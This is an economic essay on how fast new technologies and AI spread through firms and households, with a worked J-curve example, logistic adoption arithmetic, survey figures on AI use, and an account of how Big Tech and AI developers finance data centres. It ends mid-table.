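Regulation slowed some investors and helped others. A British law of 1882 allowed local governments to buy an electricity company's equipment after 21 years without paying for the value of the business. Investors complained that they might lose a company just as it became profitable, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. In the United States, state regulation freed many utilities from control by individual towns. David and Wright say this helped the utilities raise money and build regional networks,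 and the price of power fell.

Some institutions can also perform badly for years without failing. Around the time of the First World War, Greater London had about 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, which made it hard for them to share power. Some appliances and motors that worked in one district would not work in the next. But most suppliers had a local monopoly, and many belonged to local governments, so a better-run neighbour couldn't easily take their customers. In 1926 Parliament set up a board to build a national grid, which began operating in the 1930s. A private factory with equally poor methods might have lost its customers to competitors and gone bankrupt much sooner.

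### Why productivity can dip first

A firm that reorganises around a new technology may look less productive for a while. Suppose 100 workers each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to redesign the firm's methods, so output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year. If the new methods make each worker 15% more productive, output rises to $11.5 million in the third year, when all 100 are producing again.

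Economists call this path the productivity J-curve because its graph dips before it rises. The redesign is an investment, like a new machine, but statisticians usually don't count it as output, so they understate what the firm produces in the first two years. Later they may overstate the firm's productivity growth because they leave the redesign out of the capital the workers are using.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who developed the idea, counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The dip is therefore partly a measurement problem, but the firm in the example really does lose $2 million in sales over two years, and it needs 16 months of higher output to make up for that. Until then, somebody has to lend it the money or accept lower profits.

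The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, once firms had networks, better software and managers who had grown used to computers. But growth would also be weak for years if a technology never raised productivity, so weak growth alone isn't evidence that a boom will follow.

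### Measured delays across countries

The cases so far come mostly from two countries, but two studies cover many more. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 47 years after its invention, which they revised to 45 years in the version published in 2010. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average delay of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

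The researchers estimate adoption lags from the shape of a graph. The number of telephones in a country relative to its GDP, plotted on a logarithmic scale, rises steeply at first and then flattens. If a country started later, its curve is similar but further to the right, and the size of this shift gives the adoption lag. Lower telephone use moves the curve down. A curve that is still flattening quickly indicates a recent start, so the researchers can estimate when a technology arrived even if nobody kept records in the first few years.

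These are some of Comin and Mestieri's averages:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 130 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

The trend Comin and Hobijn fitted implies that something invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For something invented in 1970, the lags are about 12 and 16 years. They found that lags had been shortening for the whole two centuries, so the internet can't be the only explanation.

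Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took only two years, but solar power took 56 and electric cars 37. These figures depend a good deal on the starting date. The 37 years for electric cars start from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars around 1900.

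WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) concluded that new technologies are spreading faster than ever. That is probably right for digital technologies, but the data exaggerate the change. Fink and colleagues date 4G from 2009 and their figures end in 2023, so they could not show a 40-year lag even if some countries eventually took that long to adopt it. Their 4G data also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. In addition, phone companies could add 4G to networks they already had.

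An adoption lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people use it. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted only about 47% as intensively as Western countries did. The gap was wider for newer technologies, even though the difference in arrival times was smaller. A seller of a new product might therefore reach every country quickly and still wait decades for large sales in most of them.

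### The arithmetic of an S-shaped curve

Researchers often describe the spread of a technology within a country by an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt at first, then many, and finally the remaining few. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

Here p is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, t₀ is the year when half have adopted, and r sets the speed of adoption. While adoption is still rare, an r of 0.2 means the number of users grows by about 22% a year, and an r of 0.8 means it more than doubles each year.

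Dividing adopters by non-adopters gives a ratio that grows at the constant rate r:

p / (1 − p) = e^(r × (t − t₀))

The ratio of adopters to non-adopters is 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. If the ratio grows exponentially at a rate of r per year, this takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r, years. That is about 22 years when r is 0.2 and 5.5 years when r is 0.8.

Factory electrification fits a logistic curve fairly well. Electricity's share of factory power grew from about 5% in 1900 to 50% in 1919, which implies a growth rate (r) of about 0.15 per year. It then reached 80% over the next ten years, which implies about 0.14. At 0.15, going from 10% to 90% takes about 29 years.

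The speed of adoption also determines how much an early investor needs to earn. Suppose a network starts with 1% of its potential customers and makes no profit until it has half of them. Reaching half takes about 23 years if r is 0.2, and just under six if r is 0.8. An investor who put in $100 and wanted 8% a year would need the stake to be worth about $590 by then in the slow case and about $156 in the fast one. A project can therefore fail because customers came slowly, even if they all came eventually.

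Fitting the formula to a technology's first few years is risky because a product that everyone will eventually buy can have almost the same early sales as one that only a fifth of people will ever want. Counting adopters also leaves out how much each one uses, so a home with a single light bulb counts the same as one with a refrigerator and an electric cooker. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once the amount of use is included. Sales can keep growing long after nearly everyone has adopted.

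### How far these cases apply to AI

Electricity, railways and telecoms are only three cases, and people remember them partly because the demand arrived. The cross-country studies have the same bias, since Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from many rich and poor countries. A technology that never spread would be missing, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, might be one of these. British and French taxpayers paid to develop it, but only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' own airlines. Including more failures would make building ahead of demand look less promising than it does from these three cases.

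Comparing these technologies with AI is also difficult because none of them could do much to install itself. Railways carried rails to the end of the track, and electric motors powered the factories that made more motors. But people had to design the new factories, retrain the workers and persuade the customers. If AI could do much of that work, as Korinek has suggested it might, the years that factory owners spent learning new layouts would be a poor guide to how long AI's users will need.

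That would remove only some of the delay. An AI that could have designed a perfect electric factory in 1900 would not have changed the law or given London's electricity suppliers a reason to cooperate. The owner of a working steam engine would still have kept it unless the AI also made the electric plant much cheaper. In the earlier example, the yearly cost of buying that plant would have had to fall from $15 to less than $10.

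## How fast households and firms are taking up AI

About a quarter of US businesses with employees now use AI. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used it in any part of the business during the previous two weeks. The share that did rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

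Other surveys from the past year or so give figures of 41%, 69% and 78%. Most of the disagreement comes from what they count.

### Why the surveys disagree

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to a more detailed set of questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 of the roughly 1.2 million businesses sampled responded, or around 10%. Firms interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, but this bias is probably small because most of the survey covers other topics, such as prices and revenue.

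They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. Suppose nine firms have ten workers each and a tenth has 110. If only the largest firm uses AI, the share of firms using it is 10%, but the employee-weighted share is 55%. In the United States, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and have 56% of the jobs.

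*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, which employ 41% of workers. The share of workers who use AI may be lower, because a firm is counted even if only some of its staff use it.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, in which the share of workers who said they used generative AI at work was, by coincidence, also 41%. A Richmond Fed (2026) discussion in September 2026 put the figure at about 43%. The note also cites a survey of executives, in which firms employing 78% of the workforce used some kind of AI and firms employing 54% used language models. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

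*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

Reported AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, which according to TechInformed almost doubled reported use. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes another change in October 2026, when the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. That seems to have made little difference, since reported use was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next.

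If AI use follows a logistic curve, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% implies a growth rate r of about 0.5, compared with 0.15 for electricity in American factories. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2028, and 90% by 2033. This assumes that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI, which one year of data can't establish. The survey is also noisy. In early 2026 the share dropped 1.4 points between consecutive surveys, then recovered.

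Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months. From June to early November, about 21% to 25% were using it.

### From trying AI to reorganising work

Far fewer people use AI every day than have tried it. In the survey of workers that Allen cites, 35% had used generative AI at work in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week.

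Among firms that used AI in the Census data, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks.

A survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme found much higher adoption but a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, while 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners chose to take part in a business programme, so they probably adopt new tools sooner than most. They also judged for themselves whether AI was "fully integrated", and some might have counted using a chatbot for every email.

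| What the survey counts | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Census Bureau, late October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Bonney and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Allen, November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | Allen, November 2025 | 12% |
| Small businesses that have fully integrated AI | Goldman Sachs alumni, August 2026 | 15% |

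For investors, how much customers spend matters more than how many there are. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 63% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used it daily, yet 73% paid nothing or less than $100 a month. If each of the roughly six million US firms with employees paid $100 a month, the total would be about $7 billion a year, a small fraction of what the large cloud companies are spending on data centres. AI companies therefore need large firms as customers, or much more spending from each small one.

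AI companies' own records cover more people than any survey, but the companies publish them selectively. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists working with OpenAI, reports that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 per person. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of the business traffic it sampled through its programming interface handed tasks over to the AI. This figure and the Census finding that most firms use AI only to assist people can both be true, because Anthropic counted exchanges rather than firms, and a few companies that automate thousands of tasks a day can generate most of the traffic.

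### Computers and the internet at the same age

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind the worker survey. Almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 39% of working-age US adults used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers had reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its first PC in 1981.

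Generative AI at first spread through workplaces about as fast as computers did, and it has since spread faster. About 25% of US workers used a computer on the job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC launched, and 37% did in 1989. Generative AI reached 41% of workers in three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this comparison in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A personal computer was expensive, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. The comparison also ignores how long people use each technology. They noted that the 39% adoption rate in 2024 corresponded to AI use in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The starting dates are also disputable, since offices had computers long before 1981.

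The price difference affects how much money adoption brings in. The cheapest IBM computer cost $1,565 in 1981, so each new user brought in money immediately. A person who uses a free chatbot counts as an adopter but pays nothing and adds to the company's electricity bill.

### Organisations that can afford to be slow

Tyler Cowen expects AI to spread slowly because large parts of the economy face little competition. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the US economy. Unlike a factory, which may lose its customers if it ignores a better method, a public school or hospital that does so usually stays open. Cowen thought that replacing such institutions might take 30 years. He expected AI to raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point.

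Cowen's estimate of half is probably somewhat too high, since many hospitals and universities are also non-profits. The Census data also don't fit his argument very neatly. Health care and social assistance businesses used AI slightly more than the average business in early October 2026 (27.6% against 24.6%), while Bonney and colleagues list retail, wholesale trade and manufacturing among the laggards, even though shops face plenty of competition. So whether a firm uses AI at all seems to depend more on how much of its work involves text and data than on how much competition it faces.

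But Cowen's argument is mainly about reorganisation. A doctor's office that uses AI to write up its notes may keep the same staff and see the same number of patients. Health care's lead over other businesses has narrowed during the year, and nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. The survey leaves out government.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that mistakes in some kinds of work are too dangerous for AI to be adopted quickly. They describe a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after a doctor had already noticed the problem. That tool is much simpler than current AI, but a hospital still has to test a better one on its own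 patients, which takes time however capable the software is.

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made a broader argument in *Why Transformative AI Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve* (2023), in the online magazine The Gradient. They argued that whatever AI can't do will hold back everything else. If AI makes a share a of the work g times as fast, and the rest of the work stays as slow as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

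speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/g)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, because the other half still takes as long as before. If AI can do 90% of the work, the limit rises to ten times the original speed. The argument depends on how much of the work AI can't do, and that share has been shrinking.

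Some of Ramani and Wang's technical doubts are now out of date. They pointed out that training relied on human-made data and human feedback. Developers have since trained models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, and AI systems have proved famous conjectures. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, the best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 41% in November 2026, according to Anthropic. They also wrote that robots' dexterity lagged far behind AI's command of language. Robots have improved, but most physical work still needs people.

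Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument doesn't depend on those technical doubts. New capabilities alone wouldn't refute their forecast of slow effects, but faster reorganisation in hospitals, schools and ordinary companies would.

### What falling prices can and can't speed up

Cheaper electricity brought Samuel Insull more customers in Chicago, and AI is getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

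The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and closer to fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra until competitors catch up.

A benchmark price covers only part of what a firm pays. One reader of the article pointed out that real work also requires retries and a person to approve the result. Suppose a task costs $10 of AI and $50 of a lawyer's time for checking. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $60 to about $51, or by 15%. A model that made few enough mistakes to halve the checking would save $25, more than the $10 saved if the AI were free. Another reader noted that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so some of the fall in price may be a subsidy from investors.

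Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would buy now if a better and cheaper service is a few months away. A chatbot subscriber loses little by starting today, since they can cancel or switch next month. A firm that has to rebuild its systems may do better to wait. Suppose rebuilding costs $120 now and will cost $60 next year, because AI will do more of the work, and the new system saves $50 a year. By waiting a year, the firm gives up $50 in savings but pays $60 less to rebuild. If the new system saved $80 a year, the firm would do better to start now.

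AI that can install itself would therefore speed up adoption once it arrives, but some firms could delay projects while they wait for it. So far, few small firms have handed much work over to AI. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used agents, and 12% had software built for their own needs.

New firms might avoid the problem by building their methods around AI from the start. Allen cites evidence that younger firms use AI more, and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. In the Census data, firms with one to four employees also use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen. But replacing older firms takes time even where customers are free to switch. If new firms have 1% of a market and the ratio of their sales to older firms' sales grows 50% a year, they need about 11 years to reach half the market. If the ratio doubles every year, they need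 under seven. In schooling or hospital care, where a newcomer may need a licence and public money, the older institutions may hardly shrink. Cowen is worried about this part of the economy, and the argument that new firms will avoid the problem is weakest there.

Small firms are already buying less from one another. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, frequent AI users estimate that using AI instead of outside help saves them the equivalent of 16% of their revenue, and that they lose 7% of revenue because their own customers do the same. These are owners' rough guesses, but they suggest that AI can take business from bookkeepers and designers before those firms have reorganised anything themselves.

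### AI developers as their own best customers

Slow adoption by hospitals would delay AI progress less if AI developers were the heaviest users of their own models. AI companies have skilled staff and can change their methods without approval from a regulator or a school board. If each model helps them build the next one sooner, AI could improve rapidly even while most firms were still trying out chatbots. This is the bypass argument, and the best evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic.

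Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

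Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR's result is evidence, at least at one company, against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 doubt that more AI research would bring proportionally faster progress. They doubted it because researchers crowd around the same ideas.

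Anthropic's staff believed the effect on their own work was much larger. In informal polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if those answers were accurate, research as a whole might only have doubled in speed. By the formula above, if half of the research went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't speed up, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

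The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check.

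The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them. One year of faster progress is also a short record to extrapolate from.

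METR measured how fast the models improve, not whether other firms use them or whether customers buy enough to pay for the research. A developer earns no revenue by using its own model. Suppose it spends $100 a year on research and customers pay it $60. If AI doubles the pace of research, the developer gets two years' progress for its $100, but investors still have to supply the other $40. They may be more willing to do so because a better model might attract more outside customers later. The bypass argument therefore explains how AI could improve before most firms adopt it, but not who would pay for the research in the meantime.

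The doubling would hardly show up in GDP either. Statisticians generally value research a company does for itself at cost, so if $100 of research produces two years' progress instead of one, it still counts as $100 of investment.

The argument is stronger if it includes customers in a few fields that use AI heavily. Allen notes that demand from areas such as software engineering might be large enough to justify the investment in AI. Software firms pay with money from their own customers, so they give AI developers outside income, and many of them reorganise quickly. A developer could then do without sales to the average household or hospital for some years, as Insull did when he sold most of his electricity to streetcar companies.

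### What has happened to jobs

Most firms report no change in employment from AI so far, which suggests they are not reorganising quickly around it. In the Census data, only 2% of firms made AI-related job cuts. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

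These surveys may miss people whom firms never hired. PYMNTS found that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Young people would be affected first, since more of them are looking for their first job.

Studies of young workers disagree. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little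 exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market was at least part of the cause.

The American and French findings are compatible, because a cut in hiring changes the number of young staff long before it noticeably changes the total. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people hires 60 graduates a year, and each counts as young for four years, so it has 240 young staff. If it cuts hiring to 48 a year and everyone else stays or leaves as before, after four years it has 20% fewer young staff but less than 5% fewer staff overall. After one year the total has fallen by about 1%, which few surveys could detect.

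The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI. Canada may be adopting AI later, or the American gap may partly reflect another change in the same occupations, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The 19% figure also compares groups, so it could grow if other jobs expanded as well as if exposed ones shrank.

None of the three studies found mass layoffs like those in the Citrini memo, where the first wave begins in early 2026. People in their early twenties earn a small share of all wages, so even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would have reduced consumer spending very little so far.

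## Who is paying for the AI build-out

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Some of the money comes from AI customers. The rest comes from the profits of older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, and from investors and lenders who expect AI to earn more later.

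### What customers pay AI developers

Anthropic published its latest accounts in November 2026, before offering its shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Fortune reported that it had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with about 950 a year before. Some of these customers are probably young software companies that themselves depend on investors' money, so part of the revenue may come from within the boom.

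Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so revenue from customers roughly covered its running costs and research. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

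OpenAI's customers pay for less than half of what it spends. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Counting the shares, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. In November it raised $11 billion from investors, about the size of its third-quarter operating loss before share pay, Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports.

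Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable. A Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), says that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a cloud company sells $100 of AI and keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI's records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, so the difference in accounting can't explain OpenAI's much larger loss.

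Both companies rent most of their computers. Their accounts include the rent, but the companies that built the data centres had to fund the construction.

### What the older businesses pay

Most of that money still comes from the builders' existing businesses. In *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, Murugaboopathy (2026) added up the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle for the first nine months of 2026. The five companies generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations and put $556.9 billion into capital spending. Their capital spending had not exceeded their operating cash in any earlier year since the data begin in 2011.

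They also paid shareholders $50.6 billion, which left them $64.6 billion short. They covered that gap, about 12% of their capital spending, from reserves, borrowing and share sales. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion before paying shareholders.

The table gives third-quarter figures for four of them, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

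| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | −33.5 | 46.0 | 39% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 30.7 | 103% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 33.2 | 48% |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | – | – |

Most of these figures come from 王馨霖's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese survey of the companies' results. They imply that the three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, while their parent companies spent $172 billion on capital investment. The comparison is a little unfair because a data centre earns revenue for years after its owner has paid for it. But some of the $39 billion was unrelated to AI, and some came from AI developers spending their investors' money.

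Meta sells hardly any computing. Its AI pays off mainly by making advertisements more effective, and that gain is hard to separate from the rest of its sales.

Amazon and Alphabet have raised more than they needed to fill the quarter's gap, perhaps because both expect to spend even more next year. Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion, and Alphabet raised about $41 billion from debt and shares. In December 2025, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that these companies differed from those of the dot-com bubble because they had positive cash flow, according to TVN24's Polish report *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"*. Less than a year later, only one of the four companies in the table had positive cash flow.

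### Money that goes round in a circle

Some of the investment in AI developers comes from their own suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. Outside customers pay the developer $4 billion. The two firms report $14 billion of revenue between them, but only $4 billion of it came from outside customers.

If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a $7 billion profit on the sale but ends the year with $3 billion less cash and a stake in the developer. If outside customers pay the developer $15 billion the next year, it can use that money to buy another $10 billion of chips. If they still pay only $4 billion, the chipmaker has to invest again or lose most of the order.

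NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2025 and built it a network of data centres with Amazon's own chips. Google had invested about $3 billion and agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million chips, under a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. The same article puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion.

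According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the spending went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from customers, and it needed investors' money to cover at least the difference.

These circular deals still need outside money. Anthropic has committed to spend about $110 billion with Amazon. To fund all of that itself, Amazon would have to invest almost 14 times as much in Anthropic as it had by late 2025. Other investors and outside customers will probably have to pay for most of it.

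Companies that invest in AI developers also report higher profits when those developers' valuations rise. When investors valued Anthropic more highly in 2025, Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pretax gain on its stake, which raised its reported profit without bringing in any cash. Falling valuations lower reported profit in the same way. Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because shares it held in other companies lost value.

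Suppliers have also begun to guarantee other companies' debts. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. In June 2026, the newsletter Augment Pulse described a similar plan. Lenders would put up about $35 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease, and Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' resale value. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed. A guarantee costs a chipmaker nothing while AI sells well, but if AI sales fell short, the chipmaker might have to pay lenders just as its own orders were shrinking.

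Such deals can still make sense. A developer that borrows to buy chips has to repay the loan even if customers don't come, which is how Winstar went bankrupt and Lucent lost its money. If it pays with shares instead, it has no loan to repay, and the chipmaker takes part of the loss. The chipmaker may also be better than a bank at judging how many chips the developer can use. And companies that need each other's investments, like the power station and the data centre in the earlier example, can use such stakes to make sure both get built.

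If outside customers arrive, their payments replace the supplier's investment and the deal does no harm. The share of revenue that comes from customers spending their own money is therefore a better measure of these deals than total reported revenue.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI's financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks the rapid growth of this financing makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

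If a data-centre company defaulted, the funds that had lent to it might refuse to lend to similar projects. An AI developer could then lose the capacity it was counting on, even with plenty of customers. Some private lenders have already become choosier about data centres, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

It is hard to see who is paying partly because some of the debt doesn't appear on technology companies' balance sheets. A separate company can borrow money, buy chips and rent them to a technology company. The technology company then owes rent for years, under a commitment that can be as hard to get out of as a loan. Bloomberg gives the recent example of a $32 billion debt deal to fund SpaceX's access to chips.

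The Bank of England put the potential exposure of the "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest data centres, at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), that figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as debt. It is therefore much larger than the companies' borrowing, and they may never have to pay some of the guarantees. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that their AI-related bond issues will more than double this year to over $305 billion, or around 8% of bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

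Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices had fallen by around 4% to 6% in three months because of doubts about AI companies, but that the damage to other markets had been limited. The Bank of England did not predict a crash. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that in July the Bank had listed the conditions for investors' bets to pay off. Firms would have to adopt AI widely and profitably, builders would have to finish the infrastructure, and money would have to stay easy to raise. Slow adoption therefore threatens the financing even if the technology works.

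### Ordering computers before knowing the sales

An AI developer has to guess its future sales because computing capacity takes time to build, and guessing too high can be worse than guessing too low. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In 2026 it guessed too low and had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts.

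Suppose a developer expects its revenue to double each year, from $50 billion to $100 billion and then $200 billion. It orders computing worth 60% of the revenue it expects, and its other costs come to another 20%. But the growth comes a year late, so revenue stays at $50 billion in the second year and reaches $100 billion in the third.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
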